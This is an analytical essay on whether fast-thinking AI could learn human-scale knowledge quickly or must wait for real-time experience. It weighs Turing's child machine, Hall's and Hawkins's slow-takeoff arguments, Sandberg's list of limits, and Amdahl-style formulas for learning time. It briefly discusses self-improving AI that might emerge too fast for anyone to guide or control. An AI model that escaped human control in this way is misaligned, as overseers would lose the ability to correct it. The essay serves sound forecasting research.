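# Real-time and accelerated experience: whether fast machines could learn what humans know before they become superhuman

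## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Computers carry out elementary steps far faster than brains do, and writers on the future of AI have long asked what would happen if a machine could think as well as a human and much faster. But humans also need experience to become competent. A person needs about twenty years of it to become a capable adult and about ten more to become an expert in a field, and spends a good part of those years waiting for a teacher to answer, a prototype to break, or a customer to come back and complain. Whether a fast machine would also have to wait directly affects how long it would take to get from AI that matches humans to AI that far exceeds them.

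Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a human and switches it on with no knowledge. How long would it take to learn what a thirty-year-old engineer knows? If it also gains experience a thousand times faster, it needs about eleven days. If it gains experience only as fast as the engineer did, it needs thirty years, or perhaps twenty if it also uses the hours the engineer spent asleep. Most of the dispute is about where the answer falls between these figures.

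*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) contains both answers. Hall expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run a thousand times as fast as a human on machinery of the same cost. It could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a human's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks, "complete with all the learning, growth, and experience involved". A forty-year working life divided by a thousand is about fifteen days, so Hall evidently divided the time needed for experience by a thousand too, which assumes the point in dispute. Later in the paper he gives reasons for expecting a slower course of events, one of which is that humans take years to grow up and about a decade more to become really expert in a field. The two passages are compatible, because the later one concerns the first human-level AIs, which he thought would need a top supercomputer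 to run at roughly human speed.

### Experience and the clock

*Calendar time* is the time that passes for everybody. A system's *thinking speed* is how many times faster than a human it performs the same sequence of mental steps, so the machine in the example has a thinking speed of 1,000.

*Experience* here means events that a learner takes part in or observes, along with the outcomes that allow it to correct itself. An hour of experience is as much of this as a human would live through in an hour. The definition includes outcomes because merely being present while things happen teaches little. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews the research on human expertise and finds that skill grows from practice together with feedback. In some occupations the feedback is so poor that veterans do hardly better than novices. A comparison of professions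 reproduced in the paper puts weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters among the good performers, and parole officers, stock brokers and clinical psychologists among the bad ones. Forecasters, for example, get quick feedback because they learn the next day whether it rained.

With that unit, we can distinguish three kinds of experience. *Isochronous* (or real-time) experience comes at the pace of the world or of a human teacher, so one hour of it takes one hour of calendar time. *Accelerated* experience comes to a single learner at more than one hour per calendar hour. *Pooled* experience is what many copies or people gather at once and one learner then combines, though each copy or person may gather it in real time.

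The fast machine could read a textbook that takes a student forty hours in about two and a half minutes, because only the reader sets the pace. This is accelerated experience, though second-hand. Simulated chess can also be accelerated, because the board and opponent are both programs and a faster computer speeds up the whole game. With a crop that ripens in six months, the machine could do five hundred years' worth of human thinking between sowing and harvest but would still see only one harvest. A thousand machines with a thousand fields would see a thousand harvests in the same six months and could share what they learned, which is called pooling. Pooling is harder when the task is raising a child. A thousand households gather eighteen thousand years of child-rearing in eighteen calendar years, but if they all start with newborns, none of them has any experience of a teenager until thirteen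 years have passed.

"Isochronous" is not a standard term in this field. People discuss the same dispute under headings such as data bottlenecks, sample efficiency and the speed of experiments, and sometimes in plainer words. *Ultra Instinct* (2025), an essay on AI assistants, for example, describes assisting "at 1X speed". Humans decide where to look and where to put their hands and feet about ten times a second, and a household robot has to perceive and respond at that rate to get on with them. The essay criticizes current chat programs for slowing people down by making them type and wait their turn. But human speed also limits faster machines, because a robot that could respond ten thousand times a second would still be talking to someone who speaks at the usual speed.

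Few skills are purely of one kind. The *world-paced share* of a learning task is the fraction of learning time spent waiting for people, bodies, experiments or outcomes. Faster thinking does not shorten this waiting. The share is presumably large for crop farming and close to zero for algebra.

The learner is trying to acquire *human-scale knowledge*, which is the knowledge and skill of a competent adult or expert, including what nobody has written down. The unwritten part is *tacit knowledge*, such as a mechanic's sense that an engine sounds wrong.

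### Human-level in what?

*Human-level AI* is AI that matches competent humans, but the term is vague unless the range of work is specified. In *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of a book on the stages of AI, Hall calls human equivalence misleading because AI's abilities cross the human range at different times. When he wrote, machines had already passed humans at chess but had not yet matched them in reading and writing. He proposed "diahuman" for the whole phase in which AI capabilities are crossing the human range. He called the next stages "epihuman" AI, which is about equal to a thousand very bright people working on one project, and "hyperhuman" AI, which would surpass the whole scientific community.

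In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) distinguish between levels of ability within the human range. They note that a machine clever enough to do general household work might count as human-level but still be unable to hold a job in an AI research laboratory. They consider only machines that could hold such a job, because only those machines could improve on their own design.

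The range also determines what sort of experience the machine needs. A programmer can learn a great deal from code, which a computer runs and tests in seconds, but a nurse needs patients, who recover at their own pace. The claim that human-level AI would need thirty years may therefore be false for programming and close to true for nursing. The jobs that are easier for humans also don't have to be the first ones AI can do. Hall predicted in 2007 that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) already lists AI that helps write the code for new AI systems.

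*Superhuman capability* is performance beyond the best humans in a stated range of work. Sotala adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's division of superintelligence into three kinds, based on speed, the combined work of many lesser minds, and better quality of thought. Speed alone can therefore make a machine superhuman. Once the fast machine knows what the engineer knows, it can do the engineer's desk work a thousand times as fast, so it becomes human-level and superhuman in that work on the same day, after any waiting is over.

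*Takeoff* is the transition from human-level to far superhuman AI. Opinions differ enormously about how long it would take and what course it would follow. *Foom & Doom 1* argues for a sharp and localized takeoff, in which a much more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI emerges suddenly into an unprepared world. Loosemore and Goertzel, who think an explosion is likely, would use the word "explosion" even for a climb that lasts a century.

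### The slow argument

The case for a long wait is easiest to examine as a chain of premises.

1. Human-level competence needs human-scale knowledge.
2. That knowledge comes from experience.
3. The experience comes only at the pace of the world.
4. So a machine that thinks fast still takes years to reach human level, and further years for each advance after that.

Few writers set out the argument in full. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer and brain theorist, comes close in a remark quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a page of objections and short replies. He holds that experience and training largely define intelligence, that machines will have to train in particular domains as humans do, and that this "takes time and deliberate attention". He concludes that an exponential leap in a short period will never happen. Hall's version depends more on institutions than on the upbringing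 of a single machine. Hall argues that the scientific community needs an extended period to develop a theory, that engineers need more time to put it into practice, and that takeoff has to wait until there is a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists. The idea of bringing up a machine like a child goes back to Alan Turing.

A weaker version of premise 3 is enough for the argument, provided that the slow part of the learning is indispensable. If a tenth of the engineer's thirty years can come only at the pace of the world, no increase in thinking speed will bring the total below three years.

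The second half of the conclusion, that each advance takes further years, does not follow from the first, because a machine might need a long upbringing only once and then improve quickly. It also requires each improvement to depend on new world-paced experience, such as a round of slow experiments or a trial of the new system among people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term *generation time* for the time it takes to go once around the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. If each round takes at least a year, there can be at most ten rounds in ten years, and if each brings a finite gain, capability after ten years is finite, however steeply the gains grow from one round to the next. Capability could grow towards infinity at a definite date (a vertical asymptote) only if the generation time shrank rapidly towards zero. A minimum generation time of a year therefore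 rules out a takeoff of many rounds in a few weeks, but a single round could still bring very large gains, so slow experience would not by itself make progress gradual.

### Where the replies attack

There are three objections to premise 3, that experience comes only at the pace of the world. The first is that other people have already had the experience and recorded much of it, and a machine can read those records faster than people lived through the events. The second is that a machine can practise in simulations that run as fast as the computer allows. The third is that much of a human's thirty years goes on study, reflection and working through problems, all of which a fast mind can do in less time. Each objection could hold for part of human-scale knowledge without holding for all of it, and tacit knowledge is the obvious candidate for what they leave out.

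Premise 3 can be true even if machines pool their experience, but the conclusion then no longer follows from it. Even if no copy ever learns faster than real time, a machine with many copies need not spend thirty years collecting thirty years of experience. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies to Hawkins that a machine spread across the internet could learn from billions of sub-agents at once and pass each lesson on to the others almost instantly. Loosemore and Goertzel stress the related advantage that once a single AI has become a world expert, its owners can copy it as often as their hardware allows, while human experts have to start from scratch in every generation. Copying does not shorten the first machine's education, so to that extent it is compatible with the slow argument, but it greatly weakens the claim that every later advance requires another upbringing.

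*Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It bears on premise 2. Knowledge may well come from experience, but the thirty years is how long humans take to gain it, and a better learner might need three. Sotala in effect includes sample efficiency in the definition of intelligence when he asks how much better than humans AI could become at learning, from small amounts of sense data, which actions will serve its goals. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* also replies more bluntly that intelligence, meaning "optimization power", does not necessarily need experience of the external world. That is more a choice of definition than an argument, since a machine would still have to find out what engineers know.

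The last position denies premise 1, or at least denies that superhuman AI depends on it. On this view, a machine can do without most of what an engineer or a nurse knows, provided it is good at AI research. It could then take part in a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate on a roughly fixed stock of computers. Its successors could learn the rest of what humans know. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this possibility at length and lists the time required to train new AI systems among the possible bottlenecks. Even this route therefore involves waiting, though for a computation to finish rather than for a real-world process such as a harvest.

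### The time available

The question is whether a fast machine would have time to learn what humans know before superhuman AI arrives. The *time available* is the interval between the first capable fast learner, a machine that could learn whatever a human can and thinks faster than one, and the first superhuman system. Counting from the first human-level AI would leave out the machine's education, which is the part in dispute. Loosemore and Goertzel deliberately leave it out. They start the intelligence explosion when a sufficiently well-qualified AI begins work at a research laboratory, and they treat the years of development and training as part of the build-up. A reader who accepts the slow argument for those earlier years can therefore agree with them that what follows will be quick.

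The length of the time available depends on the answer to the question it is meant to help settle. Suppose first that superhuman AI requires human-scale knowledge, and that this takes thirty years to acquire. Then the time available is at least thirty years, and the machine has enough time because nothing superhuman can arrive until it has finished learning. Now suppose instead that skill in AI research is enough, and that some machine acquires it from papers and code and builds a superhuman system within two years. A machine that had been learning about the world in real time since the start would then have only two years of experience when the superhuman system arrived, and that system might come from a different laboratory.

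So one has to estimate both the time to acquire human-scale knowledge and the time to reach superhuman capability by the quickest route, and see which is shorter, because the time available cannot be fixed beforehand. Factors unrelated to experience can also lengthen the time to superhuman capability. Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that the first such AI might take five years to double its intelligence if it needed a rare and costly supercomputer whose owners moved slowly, and two months if it ran on ordinary hardware. Five years would give governments and companies some chance to adapt, and would give a learner in real time five years of experience, a sixth of what the engineer had.

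## The case that experience must be gained in real time

### Turing's child machine

The idea of bringing up a machine like a child started as a way to save labour. Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could hold a typed conversation well enough to pass for a human, and he thought the main difficulty was writing the program. He guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a program that imitated a child's mind and then educating it.

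Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. If he was right, programmers could write a program that imitates it fairly easily, and education and other experience would supply the rest. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

Hall estimates that bringing up a child, which takes some fraction of an adult's time for twenty years, requires less than 1% of the work of programming the adult directly. This holds even for a full-time teacher, whose twenty years would be two-thirds of a percent of the 3,000 years of work done by sixty workers over fifty years. If the machine needed company for every hour that a child is awake, the figure would rise to about 2%, or 58 working years of 2,000 hours each.

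These savings in work would not necessarily save calendar time. In principle 3,000 programmers could write the adult program in a year, although large software projects never divide up so neatly, but twenty teachers can't bring up a child in a year. Turing's shortcut therefore replaces a job that many people can share with one that has to happen in order. He was estimating effort, so he did not claim that the education would take twenty years, but he didn't expect fast hardware to shorten it either. He noted that the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he treated this as a margin of safety to cover losses of speed elsewhere.

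Turing's plan involves a further delay, because he did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing likened this to evolution and hoped it would go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. But if judging each design took a full upbringing of twenty years, an experimenter would get through two or three designs in a career. Most faults would presumably show up much earlier, though some would appear only in adult work.

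### Teachers and company

Premise 3 of the slow argument, that experience comes only at the pace of the world, is easiest to defend where the learner depends on other people. Turing argued that a teacher who communicates only through rewards and punishments can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing therefore wanted a second channel, such as a symbolic language for giving orders, which would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed. But a human teacher would still use that language at human speed.

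The delay might be years rather than centuries. *Ultra Instinct* cites an estimate that people consciously perceive only about 10 bits of information a second, although their senses receive about a billion. If a teacher could convey 10 bits a second, filling Turing's billion digits would take a little over three years without a break. This calculation is crude, because speech may well carry more than that and a pupil has to do more than store what it hears. A machine could also read written material for itself, so a teacher would not have to dictate everything.

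Live humans are harder to replace when a machine has to learn how people behave, as robots and assistants do today. According to *Ultra Instinct*, people in conversation respond to each other five to ten times a second, while the chat programs of 2025 managed one or two responses. A machine that reacted ten times a second could notice a flash of surprise on someone's face, hear a change in their tone, or stop talking when they wanted to interrupt. The essay's author works at 1X, which makes humanoid robots, so he has a commercial interest in this claim. The essay is also about how fast machines react, not how fast they learn.

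A robot would learn from the same signals it has to react to. Suppose a household robot hands someone a cup of coffee too abruptly, and the person looks startled. The robot sees only one such reaction per cup. Faster circuits would help it read the look, but they would not bring the next cup any sooner. Better perception could still help it learn more from each reaction. *Ultra Instinct* points out that slowed-down video of quick human movements shows a great deal of intelligent behaviour that text records miss. A robot that noticed all of this might need to hand over far fewer cups to learn the same lesson.

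Other social lessons take months. A new manager gradually learns which colleagues keep their promises and whether an apology has repaired a working relationship. The pace depends on how often the relevant situations arise and how long people take to change their minds, so a machine that responded faster would learn these lessons almost no sooner.

### Bodies and materials

IEEE Spectrum's *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex* names embodiment, the use of movement to learn about the world, as one of three essential features of biological intelligence that AI largely lacks. If this is correct, a learner needs something like a body, and bodies obey the laws of mechanics. A cup that slides off a table a metre high takes nearly half a second to reach the floor, whether a toddler or a robot is watching. Robot arms can move somewhat faster than human ones, but not a thousand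 times faster without breaking the objects they handle.

Learning in real time delays a robot very little when each attempt is short, because the robot can practice without stopping. A robot that takes ten seconds to lift a pan and put it down can do so ten thousand times in about 28 hours. A cook who lifts ten pans a day needs almost three years to do the same, because most of a cook's time goes to other things. The delay matters much more when the material is slow. Builders usually test concrete 28 days after pouring it, for example, and a machine would have to wait just as long to learn how its own mixture turned out.

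It is also unclear how much human competence requires a body. Turing was not too worried that a learning machine might lack legs and eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind in infancy, as proof that education can succeed if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. He left open whether to begin with an abstract activity such as chess or to buy the machine the best available sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child, and he recommended trying both. AI without a body has since begun to help write the code for new AI systems, so some economically important skills evidently do not require movement. The argument from embodiment is therefore still strong for carpentry and nursing but weak for programming.

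Keller's education shows that a learner can do without some of the usual senses, but it doesn't show whether a learner could do without all physical experience. Although she could not see or hear, she had hands, moved around the house, and lived among people.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Some lessons depend on results that nobody can have yet. Sotala's review of research on human expertise helps explain why this matters. Drawing on the psychologists Gary Klein and Anders Ericsson, he describes how experts build *mental representations* through practice. These structures in memory let them recognize a situation, know what to expect next and notice when something is wrong. Sotala retells Klein's story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot, and the fire was strangely quiet. The lieutenant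 ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known was there. He could sense the mismatch because he knew how an ordinary kitchen fire behaves.

Daniel Kahneman and Klein, whose joint paper Sotala summarizes, agree that such intuition requires stable relationships between the cues an expert can see and what happens afterwards, as well as prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". They consider firefighting and medicine fairly regular in this sense, but the future prices of individual stocks and long-term political events almost completely irregular. Sotala also cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, who found that practice contributed more to performance in more predictable activities.

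This research only partly supports the slow argument. If skill needs feedback, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster gains nothing from its speed while it waits for the result. But where outcomes come very late or never, human veterans have not learned much from them either. An intelligence analyst may never find out whether an assessment was right, so thirty years in the job may teach less than they seem to. A machine with no experience of such work would have little to catch up on. Waiting therefore holds a machine back most where outcomes are slow but informative, as with an orchard or a surgical implant that works for five years and then loosens.

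Kahneman and Klein's requirement that feedback be rapid may also partly reflect human limitations. A doctor who hears five years later that an implant has loosened may have forgotten the details of the operation. A machine with a complete record could connect the outcome to the decision much more easily. It would still have to wait five years for the result, but it might learn from one result what a human could only learn from several.

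### From a slow upbringing to a slow takeoff

Hall responds to the fear that a self-improving machine could emerge too quickly for anyone to guide or control it, a concern he attributes to the writer Vernor Vinge and to Bostrom. One of his several reasons not to be alarmed is that humans take years to grow up and about a decade more to become expert. He estimates that they have the processing power of a thousand supercomputers, so having a lot of computing power evidently does not make an upbringing short.

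The human example does not settle how quickly a fast machine would learn. A brain gets its processing power from a vast number of slow parts working at once, so it shows how long learning takes for a powerful learner with slow components. We have no example of a human mind with fast components. Hall's figures for humans are also unsourced estimates, although children clearly take years to grow up.

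Hall's argument about the scientific community doesn't depend on those figures. He suspects that an average human mind falls just short of what unlimited self-improvement requires. Even a brilliant individual can become set in one way of looking at a problem, and then further learning doesn't help. A community avoids this because its members have different biases, and over time one of them will probably find an approach that works. Hall therefore expects takeoff to require a community of machine scientists, and to be slower than people might otherwise have imagined.

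How much slower this would be depends on whether each member of the community must be educated separately. An owner could fill a laboratory with copies of one well-educated machine in an afternoon. But Hall wants a community for its variety, and identical copies would start with the same habits of thought and probably make the same mistakes. A laboratory might therefore have to educate many machines differently, but it could do so at the same time, so educating the community need not take much longer than educating its slowest member. The community would then need time to develop its theories and put them into practice, and Hall does not say how long that would take machines.

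Jeff Hawkins's objection, which Luke Muehlhauser included in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, comes from *Tech Luminaries Address Singularity*, a collection of short statements. Some of the training time Hawkins expects is the trainers' time, because someone, presumably a human, has to pay "deliberate attention" to the kind of knowledge the machine should have. If machines could choose their own lessons and train each other, this part of the delay would shrink, but the delays from using a physical body and waiting for outcomes would remain.

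Muehlhauser replies that a superintelligent machine with billions of sub-agents across the internet could gather experience everywhere at once. This doesn't tell us how long the first such machine would take to become superintelligent. It also doesn't help when a lesson takes five years to arrive, since every sub-agent would have to wait the same five years. The reply works better against Hawkins's claim that there will never be an exponential leap. If machines can pass on their training, Hawkins needs another reason to rule out exponential progress.

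He offers one in a second statement on the same list. He says that exponential growth requires exponentially growing amounts of matter, energy and time, all of which have limits. Muehlhauser accepts that physical limits exist but thinks they are far above anything that matters here. This second dispute is about the upper limit of intelligence, and even a low limit would not rule out reaching it quickly.

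### Testing the human figures

Humans take twenty years to become adults and ten more to become experts, but they spend part of that time sleeping, eating and doing other things. Twenty years at sixteen waking hours a day is about 117,000 hours. A machine that never slept could live through that many hours in 13.3 years at real-time speed. If expertise takes 10,000 hours of practice, as a popular rule has it, a human who spreads them over ten years practises for under three hours a day. A machine could do them in about 14 months. In total, the machine would need about fourteen and a half years instead of thirty, without thinking any faster than a human.

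| | Human calendar time | Hours of experience | Sleepless machine in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing up | 20 years | 117,000 (all waking hours) | 13.3 years |
| Becoming an expert | 10 years | 10,000 (practice only) | 14 months |

The first row counts every waking hour, including a child's idle ones, while the second counts only practice. An expert also learns from the rest of the working day, by watching colleagues and dealing with customers. Counting all the waking hours of the third decade would add 6.7 years to the 13.3, for a total of twenty. Counting only formal lessons would instead make childhood much shorter. If a pupil spends 1,000 hours a year in class for thirteen years, a machine could sit through all of it in about eighteen months, provided that teachers worked in shifts around the clock.

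The machine also could not always use its extra hours, because some kinds of experience depend on other people being available. It could practise algebra at night, but if it were learning to sell, it would find few customers then. A surgeon could do a year's operations in four months only if there were enough patients. Humans may benefit from sleep, if the brain uses it to consolidate what they learned during the day. A machine might need some equivalent processing, although it would not obviously have to stop work for eight hours to do it.

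It is hard to tell how much of childhood is learning and how much is biological maturation. No amount of instruction can make a six-year-old a competent welder, but the same person might learn to weld in a few months at sixteen. By then the child's hands and brain have grown, and the child has picked up a great deal of general knowledge. Because both changes happen together, we can't tell from the twenty years how long either would take alone. Hall observes that children learn in well-defined phases, as with language, and that they seem to be programmed to learn much of what they learn. A machine would not need to follow that schedule, and its builders could give it an adult-sized memory on the first day.

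Maturation could also make the human figure too low for a machine. If evolution has prepared children to learn language and to understand other people, they need less experience than a learner without that preparation. A machine like Turing's notebook, which starts with little mechanism, might then need much more than 117,000 hours to reach the same level. The human total comes from the only known learners that reach adult competence mostly in real time, and a machine could need more or less experience than they do.

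The ten-year figure is less well supported as a general rule. The research in Sotala's review links skill to how regular the task is and how good the feedback is, and both vary greatly between occupations. Sotala also describes the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union until a given date. The project scored them on a scale from 0 to 2, where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. At the end of the first year, its best participants, the "superforecasters", had a score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score had improved to 0.07.

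Most of the superforecasters had no particular expertise in the subjects of the questions. This is easy to overstate, because they were the best of a large group, were already educated adults, and could look up what specialists had written. Still, they became very good at a difficult task within two years, and the contest gave them clear scores, which many professional analysts never get. People may need a decade of experience partly because ordinary jobs give them such poor feedback.

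### A minimum wait for each skill

If the human totals do not carry over to machines, we need another way to estimate the minimum wait. We can identify the attempts that must happen in sequence because the learner needs the result of each to choose the next one sensibly. The waits in the longest such sequence add up to a minimum that faster thinking can't reduce. Everything outside that sequence can happen at the same time.

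If a loaf of sourdough takes a day, and a baker needs to adjust the recipe a hundred times, each time in response to the previous loaf, the process takes at least a hundred days. Ten thousand successive attempts at lifting pans take 28 hours. A head teacher who wants to know how a new curriculum affects children over five years of school needs fifteen years to test three successive versions. Learning the date of a battle or the proof of a theorem requires no such sequence of trials, and takes only as long as the reading or thinking involved.

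The minimum time also depends on the learner, because some learners need fewer attempts. A baker who understands yeast well might need ten loaves, and so ten days, where another needs a hundred. Shortening a single attempt is much harder. Even an ideal learner that needed only one trial of the curriculum would wait five years for the result, unless earlier signs, such as the pupils' progress after one term, predicted it well.

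Premise 3 is therefore true of some skills but false of much of what humans know. That is enough to delay a machine that must master the slow skills before it can do anything else important. Hall's secretaries would have to learn how an office works from the people in it, and his truck drivers would have to learn on roads. In Hall's account, takeoff depends on research scientists, who are a mixed case, since a mathematician may never have to wait for an experiment but a plant breeder has to wait for every season.

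## What faster thinking saves and what it cannot hurry

Even a plant breeder spends much of the year reading, planning crosses and analysing results. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster could do a thousand hours of that desk work in one hour. The total time saved depends on how the breeder splits the year between the desk and the field.

Writers who expect a fast takeoff usually begin with the desk work. Salamon (2011) lists four reasons why the transition after human-level AI could be fairly rapid. The first is that software can run at high *serial* speed, carrying out one step after another very quickly. Brains run at a fixed rate, but owners can move a software mind to whatever hardware is available. Salamon adds that technology takes years or decades to improve today but may not always do so. That is fair, but it leaves open how much of that time is spent thinking.

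### Hall's thousandfold machine

Hall predicts that within ten years of the first human-level AI, an AI a thousand times faster will be available at the same cost. He expects such a machine to take a college course in ten minutes, read an average book in one second, write one in two or three hours, and produce a lifetime's output in a couple of weeks.

We can check these figures by multiplying them by a thousand. Reading a book in one second implies a human who reads it in 17 minutes. At 250 words a minute, a person needs more than five hours to read an 80,000-word book, so the machine would really take about 19 seconds. The other figures are more plausible. Ten minutes for a course implies 167 hours of study, or about eleven hours a week for fifteen weeks. Two or three hours to write a book implies 2,000 to 3,000 hours, or one to one and a half working years. Two weeks for a lifetime's output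 implies about 38 years, which fits a working life. The same span, counted in hours, is also close to the total waking hours of someone who grows up for twenty years and works for forty.

All these figures assume that the machine never has to wait for anything. If the course includes two hours of conversation with a human tutor, the machine needs two hours and ten minutes. Hall's estimate for writing a book includes "ample research", but if that meant interviewing people, the interviews would take far longer than the writing.

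A thousandfold gain in ten years also requires speed to double every year. Hall bases this rate on Moore's law, the long-standing trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double at regular intervals, and says the burden of proof lies on anyone who doubts it. But the usual versions of the law are slower. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) uses a doubling every year and a half, which gives a hundredfold gain in ten years.

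Recent trends are slower still. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by about 49% a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI gave the same rate in November 2026. At that rate, performance per dollar grows 54-fold in ten years and a thousandfold in a little over seventeen. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, reports that the performance of the chips themselves grows by 36% a year, which comes to about 22-fold in ten years.

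Even these rates may overstate the gain in serial speed, because a chip can improve by doing more operations at once without finishing a chain of steps any sooner. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) after another, and for each one the computer generally has to read the model's stored numbers from memory. According to older figures in Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, the rate at which chips read memory doubled only every four years, which would be less than a sixfold gain in ten. Engineers can partly get around this limit by spreading a model over more chips, but that costs more, and Hall's claim is about machinery of the same cost.

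Prices have fallen much faster than hardware has improved. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of such things as knowledge and reasoning has dropped five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, a thousandfold drop takes three to four and a half years. But a lower price mainly lets an owner run more copies for the same money. It makes a single copy faster only if the savings come from a smaller model or from fewer steps.

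Hall's schedule also gives the machine more time for slow experience than his examples suggest. Suppose the first human-level AI runs at human speed and its owners keep moving it to better hardware. For the first few years it thinks only a few times faster than a human. If its speed doubles every year, it does twenty years of human thinking in about 3.9 years, and if its speed grows by 49% a year, in about 5.5. It could gather several years of real-time experience during those years, so waiting for that experience would delay it much less than it would delay a machine that started at a thousand times human speed.

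### A formula for learning time

Let *H* be the time a human needs to learn something, *w* the world-paced share of that time, and *s* the thinking speed. The human spends *wH* waiting and (1 − *w*)*H* on everything that faster thinking can shorten. A machine that needs the same experience has the same waits but gets through the rest *s* times faster, so its learning time is

*T* = *H*[*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*].

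The table applies this to the twenty years a human takes to grow up.

| World-paced share (*w*) | Learning time at *s* = 10 | Learning time at *s* = 1,000 | Learning time if thinking took no time | Greatest possible gain (1/*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 7 days | none | no limit |
| 0.01 | 2.2 years | 80 days | 73 days | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 3.8 years | 2.02 years | 2 years | 10 times |
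| 0.5 | 11 years | 10.01 years | 10 years | 2 times |

The gain is *H*/*T*. As *s* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, so the gain approaches but never exceeds 1/*w*. If half of a twenty-year learning time is world-paced, a machine that thinks ten times faster than a human takes eleven years, and making it another hundred times faster saves only about one more year. For a machine that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human, even a single week of waiting in the twenty years roughly doubles the learning time compared with no waiting.

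Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer does not speed up the part of a program that has to run one step at a time, so that part limits the total gain. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* applies this argument, known as Amdahl's law, to minds. The essay starts with a room from a Japanese cartoon series, where a year passes inside for every day outside. If Google sent its Android programmers into the room, they would come out the next day with a year's worth of new code, but the company would still have to test it in the real world, review it and get it to customers.

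The essay argues that a mind running on a computer would be better off than the people in the room because it could stay in contact with the world. At 365 times human speed, a web page that loads in one second would seem to take about six minutes, but the mind could work on something else while the page loaded.

The formula adds waiting time and thinking time as if they never overlapped. Letting them overlap completely makes little difference. At *w* = 0.1 and *s* = 1,000, the total falls only from 2.02 years to 2. Overlapping one wait with another can save much more. A learner that needs the results of five unrelated one-year trials can start them together and wait one year instead of five. The human value of *w* may therefore be too high for a machine that can manage many trials at once.

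Even a small wait that faster thinking can't shorten changes the most extreme version of the speed argument. Hutter quotes this version from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1996 imagined that computing speed doubles with every two years of work and that AIs do the work. The first doubling after human-level AI takes two years. The next takes one year, because the AIs now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

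If a tenth of the original two years, or 73 days, is instead factory time that the AIs cannot shorten, every doubling takes at least that long. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, then take 5.6 years instead of four. Speed never becomes infinite, as it does in Yudkowsky's ending, but its growth can still approach five doublings a year, or about thirtyfold, which is not slow by ordinary standards.

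### Could experiments go faster too?

So far the waits have stayed fixed, but a machine that thinks well might find ways to shorten them. The best-known argument for this answers a list of possible limits. In January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg had recently been at a workshop where some people were confident that self-improving AI would take off quickly and others that it would be slow. He asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and suggested seven candidates:

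1. the rate of economic growth
2. the availability of investment
3. the gathering of empirical information, through experiments or contact with an environment
4. the complexity of software
5. the demand for hardware compared with the supply
6. bandwidth
7. delays due to the speed of light

Loosemore and Goertzel wrote their essay as a reply to this list. The third item is close to the slow argument's premise that experience comes only at the pace of the world. They accept that some crucial experiments may be impossible to speed up, however intelligent the experimenter, but they doubt that anyone can identify these experiments in advance. For example, a clever enough experimenter studying how chips are made might use a much smaller and quicker experiment to get the same information as from growing a silicon crystal, which looks unavoidably slow. They also expect nanotechnology to speed up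 many processes that are slow today.

Laboratories want more good scientists than they can find or afford, so the supply of scientific talent limits research. Loosemore and Goertzel's main argument is that research is unlikely to have reached a second, unrelated limit at the same time, with experiments already running as fast as physics allows. They think that if the number of scientists doubled, some of the new ones would invent faster ways to experiment. They also observe that companies complain about the cost and shortage of research staff, but not that nature is too slow.

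The shortage of scientists shows that more thinking would help, but not that it would eliminate the waits. Suppose a project takes ten years, half of it thinking and half waiting for experiments. Doubling the speed of the thinking would save two and a half years, so the laboratory has good reason to want more scientists. But even infinitely fast scientists would need at least five years unless they also shortened the experiments. Demand for scientists is therefore compatible with waiting taking up any share of a project short of all of it. Complaints about the shortage also prove little, because a company can hire another chemist but can't make patients recover faster.

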